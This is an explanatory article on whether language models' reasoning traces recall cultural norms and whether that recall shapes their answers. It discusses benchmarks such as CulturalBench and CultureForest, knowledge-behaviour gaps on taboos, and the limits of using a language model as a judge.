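# Recall of cultural norms in language models' reasoning and its effect on their answers

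## What it means for a model to recall a cultural norm before answering

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many current models write out their working before giving a final answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some models have a setting that turns the trace off, so an experimenter can compare the same model with and without it.

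When a question concerns how people in some country eat, greet each other or mourn, a model's reasoning trace often contains statements about local customs that were not in the prompt. These statements are recalled cultural norms. It is hard to check whether a model answers correctly because it stated the right custom, since the same model produces both the trace and the answer, and both could come from something that never appears in the text.

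A cultural norm is a statement of what people in a given culture commonly do, expect or avoid. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how widely a norm applies. It separates universal norms, which people uphold across cultures, religions and regions, from culturally specific ones, which have meaning or force within a particular culture. Culturally specific norms lead to culture-dependent questions, whose correct answer changes with the culture. *FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) gives the example of when in a meal one drinks soup. This question has no single right answer unless it specifies a country, because "before the main dish" fits the United States and "after the main dish" fits China.

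### The Ghost Festival question

The Ghost Festival falls on the fifteenth day of the seventh month of the Chinese lunar calendar. By tradition, the spirits of the dead wander among the living during that month. CulturalBench, a test of models' cultural knowledge, includes a question about what people in Chinese culture should avoid during the festival. The options are dining out, getting a haircut, swimming and going out, and the benchmark counts swimming as correct.

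*x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes two reasoning traces for this question. The first comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasoning in English. It begins with general facts about the festival and then lists several possible taboos: going out at night is inadvisable because the spirits are more active, a haircut is bad luck because the spirits might take the hair, and swimming could be risky if there are spirits near water. The trace includes a doubt about swimming and then moves on, but it returns repeatedly to the haircut, which the model wrongly gives as its final answer.

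The second trace comes from x1-Qwen3-32B, a version of the same model that Ye and colleagues retrained to choose the language it reasons in. The trace is in Chinese and covers the options in order. According to the trace, some people may avoid eating in public in case the food attracts ghosts, though this may vary by region. It links the taboo on haircuts to the Lunar New Year and expresses doubt that anything similar holds for the Ghost Festival. For swimming, it mentions a danger and describes the taboo as common. It describes "going out" as too general because the option gives no time of day. The final answer is swimming.

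Other sources support the gold answer. In an interview in the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Ghost Month and Not Swimming During Zhongyuan Festival* (2026), a speaker remembers adults warning children that water ghosts would pull them under to take their place. The South China Morning Post's *Hungry Ghost Festival* gives much the same reason, and the reference publisher EBSCO lists swimming among the month's taboos. The haircut taboo is also real, but the documented version applies to the first lunar month. The USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Haircut in the First Lunar Month Kills Your Uncle??* records a saying that a haircut in that month will kill one's mother's brother, and Yang, in *‘Biggest gamble for Chinese’*, describes people hurrying to the salon before the new year for fear of bad luck. Some families may avoid haircuts in Ghost Month as well, but Qwen3-32B plausibly made its mistake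 by attaching a real norm to the wrong time of year.

Both models' traces mention haircuts and swimming. Qwen3-32B's trace notes the danger of swimming but gives it little weight, and the x1 version's trace does the same with haircuts. The trace that led to the correct answer also contains an error. In Ye and colleagues' English translation, it explains the New Year taboo by a pun between the Chinese words for "hair" and "fortune" (发 and 福), which are not homophones.

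### Possession, recall, application and cause

A model possesses a norm if it can tell the norm from its negation when asked directly. An experimenter could test this for the swimming taboo by presenting the statement that Chinese tradition discourages swimming during the Ghost Festival, then the statement that it does not, and checking whether the model accepts only the first. A model that possesses a norm may still fail to recall it when it is relevant. For example, if the English trace had stopped after night outings and haircuts, the model might still have confirmed the swimming taboo when asked directly. Its wrong answer would then have reflected a failure to recall the norm rather than ignorance of it.

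A model recalls a norm when the norm appears in its trace without anyone having supplied it. The norm may be false, or it may apply to a different occasion, as the haircut taboo probably did. A model can also recall a true norm and not use it, as happened with the swimming norm in the English trace. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, citing earlier research which found that models recognise differences in values between countries but often fail to adjust their advice accordingly.

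A model applies a norm when its answer follows from one it possesses, recalls or was given, as in the x1 version's choice of swimming. Application does not require the model to write the norm down first. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answers more than three quarters of the CulturalBench questions correctly with reasoning off, when there is no trace in which it could recall a norm.

Some of those correct answers may involve no norm. In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested a shortcut that ignored the text of each multiple-choice question and picked the option whose numerical representation was closest to that of the country's name. This scored 40.4%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. An answer that agrees with a norm is therefore weak evidence that the model possesses it.

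Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. A recalled norm causes the answer if changing or removing the statement of that norm, with everything else held fixed, would change the answer. Because a model's output is partly random, the effect is usually a difference in how often the model gives that answer with the statement in the trace and without it.

A model could recall a norm and give a matching answer without the recall causing the answer. Texts about the Ghost Festival often mention swimming, so a model trained on them might favour "swimming" as soon as it has processed the question. It could then write a trace that goes through the options and states the taboo about water when it reaches "swimming". Deleting that statement would not change the answer. A reader could not tell this trace from one in which the recalled taboo determined the answer. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen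 (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, make the general point that a model's stated explanation can differ from the computation that produced its answer, however fluent the explanation is.

The same doubt applies to the wrong answer. The repeated remarks about haircuts in the English trace may have pushed Qwen3-32B towards that option, or they may have followed from a preference it already had. Comparing the two printed traces cannot settle this. They illustrate recall well but give very little evidence about its effect, because they differ in too many ways. One is in English and the other in Chinese, the second model has had extra training, and another run of either model might have gone differently.

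### Where the questions and norms come from

To build CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues asked people to think of customs from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI assistant turned each custom into a four-option question, which the contributors revised to make it harder for a model. Five annotators from the relevant region, selected by nationality and by where they had lived before the age of 18, then answered each question. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four annotators agreed on an option. That left 1,696 questions in English, covering 45 countries and regions and 17 topics.

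The benchmark has an easy version, which is multiple choice, and a hard version, in which the model judges each of the four options true or false and must get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models that Chiu and colleagues tested, scored 89.6% on the easy version and about 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4%.

FORK is much smaller, with 184 questions about food, covering utensils, tipping and other table customs. Each has two options, one that fits the United States and one that fits somewhere else. Thirty-one questions don't indicate the country, 70 imply it through a clue such as the name of a dish, and 83 name a country or a well-known city. Palta wrote them by hand from web searches, blog posts and travel guides, and about 92% concern China, Japan, India or the United States. Each question is worth more than half a percentage point, so a two-point gap between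 models is a difference of three or four questions.

The Cultural Atlas is a reference work that the Australian broadcaster SBS and two partner organisations created in 2016 to inform the Australian public about other cultures. According to its *FAQ*, it has more than 70 profiles, chosen by the size of each migrant population in Australia, and some of the content may reflect an Australian context. Its *Our Process* page describes how researchers interview members of each community and show them the draft before outside experts review it. *NormAd* (2024) takes etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Atlas and turns them into short situations in which a character follows or breaks a norm. Experimenters therefore have a documented norm for each situation, which a question and gold answer alone would not give them.

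### What counts as a correct answer

All of these sources organise norms mainly by country. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark that tests cultural norms with images, defends this by arguing that countries reflect shared history and lived experience and give researchers a practical place to start. Palta and Rudinger are more cautious, calling the country a "coarse-grained proxy for culture" and pointing out that many countries can share a custom and that a single country can have many.

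The Ghost Festival shows that "Chinese culture" is both wider than China and less uniform than the phrase suggests. Free Malaysia Today's *10 terrifying taboos of the Hungry Ghost month* (2019) describes Chinese communities in Malaysia keeping the festival and its taboos. The speaker in the USC Digital Folklore Archives interview says the swimming taboo is found mainly in Fujian, Guangdong and Taiwan. The speaker adds that younger people who do not really believe in ghosts may still stay out of the water, just in case, so a norm can persist after the belief behind it has faded.

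Annotators encounter this variation when they check benchmarks. The two Indian annotators for FORK agreed on only 76% of the questions about India, and they disagreed about tipping, which varies across the country. The Chinese annotators agreed on 97%, but noted that some of the practices held in other regions but not in their own. Chiu and colleagues found that people living in England might be unable to answer questions about Welsh customs, so they sent such questions to people in the relevant part of the United Kingdom. Their recruitment platform let them select people by region only in Britain and the United States.

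A vote of four out of five is also a looser standard than it sounds. If 70% of a country's people would choose an option, and the five annotators are drawn at random from that population, the option gets at least four votes about 53% of the time. So a gold answer can easily be one that three people in ten would reject. A gold answer also doesn't show that the other options are baseless. The Ghost Festival question has a single gold answer, so no option besides swimming got four votes, but "going out" could have received three.

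An alternative is to ask people how appropriate a behaviour is and average their ratings, which preserves differences of degree that a vote loses. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses such a survey, in which 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated everyday behaviours on a six-point scale. The samples were not nationally representative, since on average 70% of the participants in each society were students. An average also still describes a group, and the Cultural Atlas' *About* page warns against using its profiles to predict an individual's behaviour.

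In these benchmarks, an answer is "correct" if it agrees with what most of a small panel, or a careful reference work, reports as usual in a country. This standard is good enough for many comparisons. If an experimenter runs the same questions with and without a recalled norm, errors in the gold answers affect both runs, so the difference between the scores is easier to trust than either score alone. The standard works less well when a trace recalls a real custom that only a minority follows, because the benchmark marks the resulting answer wrong and makes an accurate recall look mistaken.

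### The claim to test

Ye and colleagues write that recall alone "does not guarantee correctness" but "plays a critical role in shaping the final answer". One example is enough to show the first claim. In its English trace, Qwen3-32B mentions the danger of swimming but still gives the wrong answer, the haircut.

The second half is a causal claim and needs much more evidence. Ye and colleagues support it by using another language model to find and check recalled norms, and by showing that their retrained models recall norms more accurately and also answer more questions correctly. That result could occur because better recall produced the better answers or because the retraining improved the two separately. Telling these apart requires experiments that change only what the model recalls.

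## Checking whether the model knows the norm

A model may answer a culture-dependent question wrongly because it has not learned the norm, does not recall it, or does not apply it correctly. If it has not learned the norm, a longer reasoning trace can only lead to a guess or an inference from other information. Testing first whether the model has learned the norm therefore shows an experimenter on which questions recall could have helped.

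The *CultureForest* benchmark (2026) lists the norms behind each gold answer, so researchers can measure which norms a model knows separately from how well it uses them.

### Questions built on three norms

The benchmark has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, in eight areas of life such as greetings, naming and business. Each question uses three norms from the Cultural Atlas on the same topic and country. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a scene and four options for each question. Option A breaks only the first norm, B only the second and C only the third, while D breaks none. GPT-4.1 then added irrelevant detail to the scenes and gave each violation a well-meaning excuse, so that an option's tone would not reveal the answer.

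One question describes an engagement party in Kabul, where a young man who has been studying abroad wants to greet his female cousin. The three norms are to gesture and offer things with the right hand, to avoid physical affection with the opposite sex in front of people one doesn't know well, and not to wink at the opposite sex. In the wrong options, the man offers his left hand, touches his cousin's shoulder, or winks. In the correct option, he stops at a distance, puts his right hand on his chest and greets her.

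Human reviewers compared the options with the norms and found that 97.7% of items followed the pattern exactly. They were told to judge by the supplied norms rather than their own knowledge, so this figure measures how often GPT-4.1 followed the pattern, not whether people in Kabul would agree with the gold answer.

Each question comes in three formats:

- In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of the four options.
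- In the true/false format, which resembles the hard version of CulturalBench, the model judges each option separately and must get all four right.
- In the open format, the model sees no options and writes its own advice. A small classifier then labels the advice as satisfying, violating or neutral towards each norm, which gives a score from −100 to 100.

Every large model scored above 90% on multiple choice. On the true/false format, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest at 53.25%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96% to 31%. Part of this drop occurs because a model must judge all four options correctly. A model that gets 85% of single judgements right, with independent errors, gets all four right only 52% of the time. The rest is probably because the model can no longer compare the options. When it sees all four together, it can pick the most cautious one without being sure that the other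 three are wrong.

OpenAI's o3 had the best open score, 59.89. The classifier labelled fewer than 1% of the large models' answers as violations, so these models rarely lost points by recommending something offensive. Neutral labels were far more common, at 26% to 47% depending on the model and how strict the norm was. Some of these neutral answers may be harmless. For example, good advice for the man in Kabul could easily leave out winking, and the classifier might then mark it neutral on that norm.

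### Asking about the norm and its opposite

To test whether a model knows a norm, *CultureForest* has GPT-4.1 rewrite the norm, with as few changes as possible, into a statement that contradicts it. The model being tested labels both the original and the contradiction true or false for the country in question, and has to get both right.

The second half of the test matters because many models agree with almost anything that sounds cultural. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) uses a pair of scenarios for each of 81 Persian customs, one in which a person follows the custom and one in which a person breaks it. Google's Gemma3-12B accepted 92% of the fitting behaviours but rejected only 31% of the violations. It therefore judged both scenarios correctly for at most 31% of the customs, but would have scored 92% on a test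 that included only the fitting behaviours.

Testing only whether a model accepts fitting behaviour, or only whether it rejects violations, can even reverse a conclusion. Sakhaeirad and colleagues compared Llama3.1-8B with Dorna2-8B, a version further trained on Persian text. Acceptance of fitting behaviour rose from 63% to 91%, which alone would suggest that the model had learned the norms, but rejection of violations fell from 73% to 30%.

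The two-sided test also has weaknesses. A model that guesses passes it for a quarter of norms. Many Cultural Atlas norms are also long. The Afghan norm on physical contact, for example, covers handshakes, male friends holding hands, contact between mothers and sons, and what is acceptable at home. A contradiction might change only one of these points, so a model could fail the test even though it knows the part needed to answer the question, or pass without knowing that part.

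### Splitting accuracy by what the model knows

Let K be the share of a question's three norms that the model possesses, so that K is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and let Y = 1 mean that the model answers correctly. The model's overall accuracy is then

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | K = k) × P(K = k), summed over the four values of k.

P(K = k) is the share of questions for which the model possesses k norms, and P(Y = 1 | K = k) is its accuracy on those questions. The table shows the formula applied to two imaginary models. All its numbers are invented.

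| Norms possessed | Model A: share of questions | Model A: accuracy | Model B: share of questions | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 15% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| 3 of 3 | 50% | 60% | 35% | 70% |

The sum for model A is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.49, or 49%. For model B it is 54%. Model B knows fewer norms but answers more questions correctly because it is more accurate at every level of knowledge.

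*CultureForest* reduces the four levels to two. A question counts as "with knowledge" if the model possesses two or three of its norms, and as "without knowledge" if the model possesses one or none. Model A would score 54% with knowledge and 27.5% without, a gap of about 27 points. This grouping can mislead, because the one missing norm may be the one that matters. If a model possessed the Afghan norms about hands and touching, the question would count as "with knowledge", but the model could still accept the wink.

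In the real results, which use the true/false format, large models were consistently more accurate when they knew the norm than when they didn't. But the share of norms a model knew did not explain which models did best. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the large models in this analysis but knew the smallest share of the norms, much like model B.

The gap between known and unknown norms also depended on model size. *CultureForest* ran the same analysis on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and found a negligible gap at 0.8 and 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). From 4 billion up, the gap was clear and the models also possessed a larger share of the norms. *CultureForest* takes this to mean that the small models have relevant knowledge but cannot use it.

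The lack of a gap has a simpler explanation for at least the smallest model. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.3% on the true/false format, where guessing would give 6.25%. A model that can hardly do the task will score near chance whether or not it knows the norms.

### Why known and unknown norms are not a fair comparison

The gap between known and unknown norms is a correlation, so knowledge of the norm may not cause it. A model is more likely to have learned norms that many texts describe, and questions about those norms may be easier for other reasons. For example, the training data may include more text about the country in general, or the situation may resemble others in that data.

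Knowledge and scores both vary by country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that models estimated norms somewhat more accurately for more developed societies. In *CultureForest*, a large model's true/false scores differed by 29 to 55 points between its best and worst countries.

Another invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 60% of questions are easy and 40% are hard, and that a model knows the norms for 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Suppose also that it answers 60% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, whether or not it knows the norms. Its accuracy would be 52% on the questions whose norms it knows and 37% on the rest, a gap of 15 points, even though knowing the norms has no effect on its answers in this example.

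The possession test also resembles the question. If a model tends to answer "true" whenever a certain topic comes up, it will accept both the false norm in the possession test and the inappropriate behaviour in the question. The two failures would then occur together without one causing the other.

An experimenter could reduce these problems by comparing questions from the same country and topic that are equally hard for other models. Keeping the question the same and changing the information available to the model is better still. *CultureForest* did this by putting all three norms into the prompt and running the true/false questions again. Every model improved, and the large models gained similar amounts and kept roughly the same ranking. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gain grew with model size at first and then levelled off.

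*CultureForest* concludes that the bottleneck for larger models shifts from having the knowledge to using it. The errors that remain when all three norms are in the prompt support this, since a lack of knowledge of those norms can't explain them. The levelling-off is weaker evidence, because larger models already have more of this knowledge and the prompt therefore adds less.

Supplying the norms also doesn't show whether a model lacked a norm or failed to recall it, because a supplied norm could improve the answer in either case. If answers improved even when the model already knew the supplied norm, failed recall would be the likely reason, but *CultureForest* reports the gain for all questions together. A supplied norm may also affect answers more than a recalled one, since *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models often follow a contradictory norm in the prompt while keeping their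 knowledge of the country.

### Correct answers without the norms

Larger Qwen3.5 models also did better on questions for which they possessed at most one norm. *CultureForest* examines three reasoning traces to see how models do this. In each, the model correctly judged an option to be inappropriate.

The Nepalese example is the easiest to explain, because general business ethics were enough to reach the answer. A foreign businessperson has agreed on a price with a company in Nepal and then asks for a further reduction. The norm is that one shouldn't push for more once both sides have agreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that reopening a confirmed deal is bad faith in most business cultures, and added that the senior manager might lose face.

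In the Ukrainian example, an acquaintance at a café in Kyiv asks Maksym how he is. Maksym wonders aloud whether to greet everyone in a particular order, gives his first name and talks about his week. The violated norm is that Ukrainians have no particular order for greetings. The reasoning trace is from V3.2, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and describes a fixed order as out of place because the scene is relaxed. The model's answer was correct, but the trace also contains an objection to Maksym giving his name, which contradicts another of the question's norms, that people introduce themselves by first name in casual settings.

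The third example raises a doubt about the possession test. A Filipino woman born abroad leaves her mother's maiden name off a passport application. Qwen3.5-27B's trace includes the statement that the Philippine authorities require this name wherever the applicant was born, which is very close to the norm. *CultureForest* describes this as the model's own facts happening to coincide with the norm, but the model may have already known the relevant part. The benchmark's version of the norm also includes a claim about how the mother's name becomes part of a person's legal name, and a model could get that claim wrong in the test.

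These cases make it plausible that a model can reach a correct answer by general reasoning, but they don't show how often this happens. Each case is also a single true/false judgement, which a random guess gets right half the time. Three of the four options in every question are inappropriate, so a model that leans towards "false" will often judge a given option correctly.

### The same questions with reasoning on and off

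*CultureForest* found only modest gains from reasoning across a range of model sizes, though writing a reasoning trace might be expected to help if models often know norms that they fail to use. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on average with reasoning on. *CultureForest* ran each question three times. The table gives percentages for the two closed formats and the −100 to 100 score for the open one.

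| Format | Average, reasoning off | Average, reasoning on | Best of three, reasoning off | Best of three, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 95.23 | 94.29 | 95.63 | 96.91 |
| True/false | 52.83 | 49.28 | 54.70 | 62.38 |
| Open | 48.03 | 45.48 | 58.33 | 56.88 |

In the true/false row, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points with reasoning on, while the share of questions that the model solved at least once in three tries rose by 7.7 points. The model's answers varied more with reasoning on than with it off, when it gave much the same answers each time and so solved barely more questions in three tries than in one.

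One possible reason is that the model recalls the right norm in some traces and not in others. But chance variation alone would have a similar effect. A model that guessed on the true/false format would get 6.25% of questions right on average and about 18% right at least once in three tries, without recalling any norm. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to check, on questions the model sometimes solves, whether the norm appears more often in successful traces than in failed ones.

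Reasoning also had mixed effects on fairness between countries. In the comparison across model sizes, it widened the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries on both closed formats. For Claude Sonnet 4, it narrowed the gap on the true/false format from 48 points to 38.

### Taboos that models know and still break

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem with ordinary-sounding requests. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and wrote two sets of questions. Knowledge questions ask directly whether, say, one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. Trap questions hide the taboo in a request, such as one for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. GPT-4o then judged whether each response broke the taboo.

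For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the results in English were as follows:

| | Respected the taboo | Broke the taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the taboo | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| Did not know it | 1.2% | 3.3% |

He et al. call the 68.2% a gap between knowledge and behaviour. GPT-4o-mini broke 71% of the taboos it knew and 73% of those it didn't, so knowing a taboo made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B broke slightly more of the taboos it knew (69%) than of those it didn't (62%). These comparisons are rough because the unknown taboos make up only 4.5% and 8% of the total.

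The size of the gap depends heavily on how He and colleagues measured each side of it. Their knowledge test is lenient. The example questions ask only whether the forbidden thing is acceptable, so a model that always answered "no" would appear to know every taboo. A separate set of questions about harmless behaviour checks for this, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly objected to the behaviour in about 20% of them. The model also answered only 76% of the knowledge questions correctly, yet the table lists it as knowing 95% of the taboos. There are more than three knowledge questions per taboo, so one correct answer may have been enough for a taboo to count as known.

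The behaviour test, by contrast, is hard to pass. GPT-4o was told to write trap questions that pressure a model into ignoring the taboo, and reviewers were told to delete any that didn't produce a violation. The judge also counted a response as a violation if it avoided the harmful request but didn't point out the taboo. Ordinary users would probably see far fewer violations. Some violations may not be failures of recall, because a model could recall the taboo and still do what the user asked.

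Training reduced the gap. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,100 examples, including 658 trap questions with answers that decline, explain the taboo and suggest an alternative. The share of taboos that the model knew and respected in English rose from 29% to 75%. This suggests the model could use much of its knowledge once it had learned to look for taboos, though the training answers also supplied some of that knowledge.

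Reasoning also changes how much a model appears to know. In the study, Qwen3-8B answered 70% of knowledge questions correctly with reasoning on and 63% with it off, while the share of trap questions on which it broke a taboo was 69% with reasoning on and 76% with it off. An experimenter who tests knowledge with reasoning off and then studies answers with reasoning on may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know some norms it can retrieve.

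### Names that models recognise but do not produce

Other researchers have looked for unused knowledge inside the model. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, studied 18 open models with questions about mythology. They chose 27 roles, such as the sun god, and identified the figure who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish and Chinese.

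Chelombitko and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a name's tradition from the models' internal activity. It was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the names' spelling. The models scored 67% when picking the right name from ten options, but 26% when producing the name themselves. The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but lose it when they turn it into words.

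The drop from 67% to 26% may not be a failure of recall, because the two tasks need different knowledge. Each of the ten options came from a different tradition, so a model asked for the Norse sky god could succeed by noticing which name was Norse, without knowing what that god did. The probe has the same limitation, because it identifies a tradition from a name and doesn't test whether the model can find a name from a role.

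The scoring also widens the gap. The gold answer for the Norse sky god is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief Norse sky god is Odin. A model that answered "Odin" would be marked wrong, but the same model could easily choose Thor from a list where it is the only Norse name. Some of the missing 41 points are therefore probably due to the questions, so not all of them should be called "suppressed".

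Evidence from translation points more directly to recall. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that chose the correct meaning of a culture-specific expression from a list and then mistranslated the expression. Several models translated such expressions better when they first had to identify and explain them, which suggests that they had some of the knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Chelombitko and colleagues turned reasoning traces off, so their experiment does not show whether models would produce more of the names if they first wrote down what they remembered.

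## Finding and scoring recalled norms in a reasoning trace

A possession test shows only which norms a model could recall, so researchers have to search its reasoning traces to find the ones it does recall. One run of CulturalBench produces 1,696 traces, so they usually have another language model or a text-matching program do the search. The resulting counts depend heavily on what researchers tell it to look for.

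### How Ye and colleagues counted recalled norms

Ye and colleagues measured recall with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in two steps:

1. **Extraction.** GPT-5-mini receives the question, the gold answer and the whole reasoning trace. It decides whether the trace recalls any cultural norms that directly support or justify the gold answer, and copies out only those passages.
2. **Checking.** GPT-5-mini receives the question, the gold answer and one of the copied passages, without the rest of the trace. It returns "True" if the passage makes a "decisive and indispensable contribution" to reaching the gold answer and "False" if it doesn't. According to the instructions, being relevant is not enough.

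Ye and colleagues report the average number of extracted passages per trace and the percentage that passed the check, which they call recall accuracy. The table shows their results on CulturalBench for three sizes of Qwen3 and the x1 version of each. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of passages by the percentage that passed or failed.

| Model | Recalls per trace | Passed the check | Passing recalls per trace | Failing recalls per trace |
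|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.366 | 47.7% | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| x1-Qwen3-4B | 2.662 | 53.4% | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.353 | 49.1% | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| x1-Qwen3-14B | 2.765 | 55.3% | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.561 | 45.8% | 1.63 | 1.93 |
| x1-Qwen3-32B | 3.000 | 56.7% | 1.70 | 1.30 |

The last two columns suggest that the x1 models' higher pass rate comes mostly from leaving out norms that weren't decisive. At every size, the x1 model's traces average about 0.5 fewer failing recalls than the original's. The number of passing recalls hardly changes, falling slightly at 4B and 14B and rising slightly at 32B, so there is little sign that the x1 models recall decisive norms the originals missed. Ye and colleagues conclude more broadly that reasoning in a culture-associated language makes recall more efficient and more accurate.

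Even the small rise in the number of passing recalls at 32B may result from a misprint. Ye and colleagues report a 7.902-point gain in pass rate at that size, but the two percentages they print differ by 10.912 points. If the gain is right and one of the percentages is wrong, the number of passing recalls fell slightly, either from 1.74 to 1.70 or from 1.63 to 1.61.

The multiplication is exact only if Ye and colleagues pooled all the recalls before calculating the percentage. Suppose one trace has a single recall, which passes, and another has five, of which one passes. The true average is one passing recall per trace. But averaging the two traces' percentages gives 60%, and multiplying that by the average of three recalls per trace gives 1.8. "Average recall accuracy" could describe either method, so the estimates in the table could be quite inaccurate.

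### What the check leaves out

The "accuracy" score doesn't measure whether recalled norms are true, because Ye and colleagues did not ask GPT-5-mini to judge truth. People may well avoid going out at night during the Ghost Festival, but this norm can fail the check because it doesn't single out swimming as the answer. A false claim that Chinese law bans swimming during the festival could pass, because it would settle the question in favour of swimming. GPT-5-mini might reject a claim it recognised as false, but Ye and colleagues did not instruct it to. The 45.8% for Qwen3-32B therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the norms it recalled were false.

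The check also doesn't measure how the model used the norm, because GPT-5-mini receives the passage without the rest of the trace. For example, the gold answer to the Ghost Festival question is swimming, so the extraction step should return only the remark in Qwen3-32B's English trace that swimming could be risky, and skip everything about haircuts. If that remark passed the check, the trace would have a recall accuracy of 100% despite its wrong final answer.

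An extractor limited to norms that support the gold answer can't find the norms that led a model to a wrong answer. It may also miss norms that helped by ruling out other options. For example, the Chinese trace from the x1 model links the haircut taboo to the New Year, which is a reason to doubt the haircut option but doesn't directly support swimming, so GPT-5-mini could reasonably leave it out.

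Using the gold answer also makes it hard to tell whether recall makes answers correct. A trace that ends in the gold answer will usually contain some argument for it, even if the model was already likely to give that answer before it wrote the argument. This detector would therefore almost certainly find more passing recalls in correct traces than in incorrect ones, and the difference would be very weak evidence that recall helped.

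But this problem is too small to explain the x1 models' higher pass rates. Their accuracy on CulturalBench was higher than the original models' by 1.9 points at 4B, 3.3 at 14B and 0.7 at 32B. Even in the extreme case where every recall passed in correct traces and failed in incorrect ones, the pass rate would have risen by only those amounts, assuming both kinds of trace had equally many recalls on average. The actual rises were between 5.7 and 10.9 points, so the x1 models' traces must also differ in some other way.

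The x1 models' reasoning may be more focused, as Ye and colleagues believe. But the x1 models write many of their traces in languages other than English, and GPT-5-mini may divide a Chinese text into passages differently from an English one. GPT-5-mini also helped to select the x1 models' training examples by scoring how well each response reflected the relevant cultural knowledge, so the x1 models may have learned to write in a way that GPT-5-mini rates highly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as a judge can be biased, but respond that they use its scores only to compare reasoning languages. This helps if the bias affects both sides of a comparison equally, but a preference for the x1 models' style would favor one side.

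### Recall scores and correct answers

Ye and colleagues report only averages for each model, so their results don't show whether a trace with more passing recalls was more likely to end in the right answer. That comparison would be the most important evidence for their claim about recall "shaping the final answer".

The averages give a rough indication that the detector's scores do not follow accuracy closely. With reasoning on, the original Qwen3 models answered 70.9%, 78.2% and 81.3% of the CulturalBench questions correctly, in order of size. Their passing recalls per trace were almost identical, at 1.61, 1.65 and 1.63, and the most accurate model had the lowest pass rate. The x1 models show a similar mismatch, since the pass rate rose most at 32B, where accuracy rose least. This comparison covers only three sizes of one model family, and a larger model may apply the norms it recalls more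 reliably. But if the detector measured something that largely determined the answer, its scores would probably follow accuracy more closely.

### Comparing the labels with human ones

Ye and colleagues also report no human check of GPT-5-mini's labels, so nobody knows how often a careful reader would agree with them.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) did such a check for mathematical reasoning in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They wanted a language model to sort the sentences of reasoning traces into eight types, such as planning, exploring and verifying. They wrote a guidebook and labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, taken from 15 models' responses to nine problems. They then had four candidate models label the same sentences and chose GPT-5, which agreed with the human labels on 86.3% of them.

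Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5's kappa was 0.83, which implies a chance agreement of about 20%. Correcting for chance matters more when there are only two labels. About half of the recalls passed Ye and colleagues' check, so two judges who labelled them at random in those proportions would agree about 50% of the time. An agreement of 86% would then give a kappa of only 0.72.

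Cultural norms would probably be harder to label than sentences from a maths solution. A reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a sentence is a plan or a calculation, but must also know the culture to judge whether a norm is true.

### A scale based on wording

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) analysed traces without using a language model as the judge. Their dataset, CAPRI, consists of conversations with hints about where the user lives, such as a local name or a phone number's format. The user then asks about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer shows, and the model should answer in the unit people in the user's country would expect.

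Miao and colleagues gave each trace the highest of four levels that it reached:

| Level | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No cultural reasoning | The model reads the time off a clock |
| L1 | A cultural hint, with no conclusion drawn from it | The user mentioned A4 documents and Hancom Office |
| L2 | A link from the hint to a country | Felipe Neto is a Brazilian influencer, so the user may be from Brazil |
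| L3 | A link from the country to the answer | Zhang Wei is a Chinese name, so the unit should perhaps be km/h |

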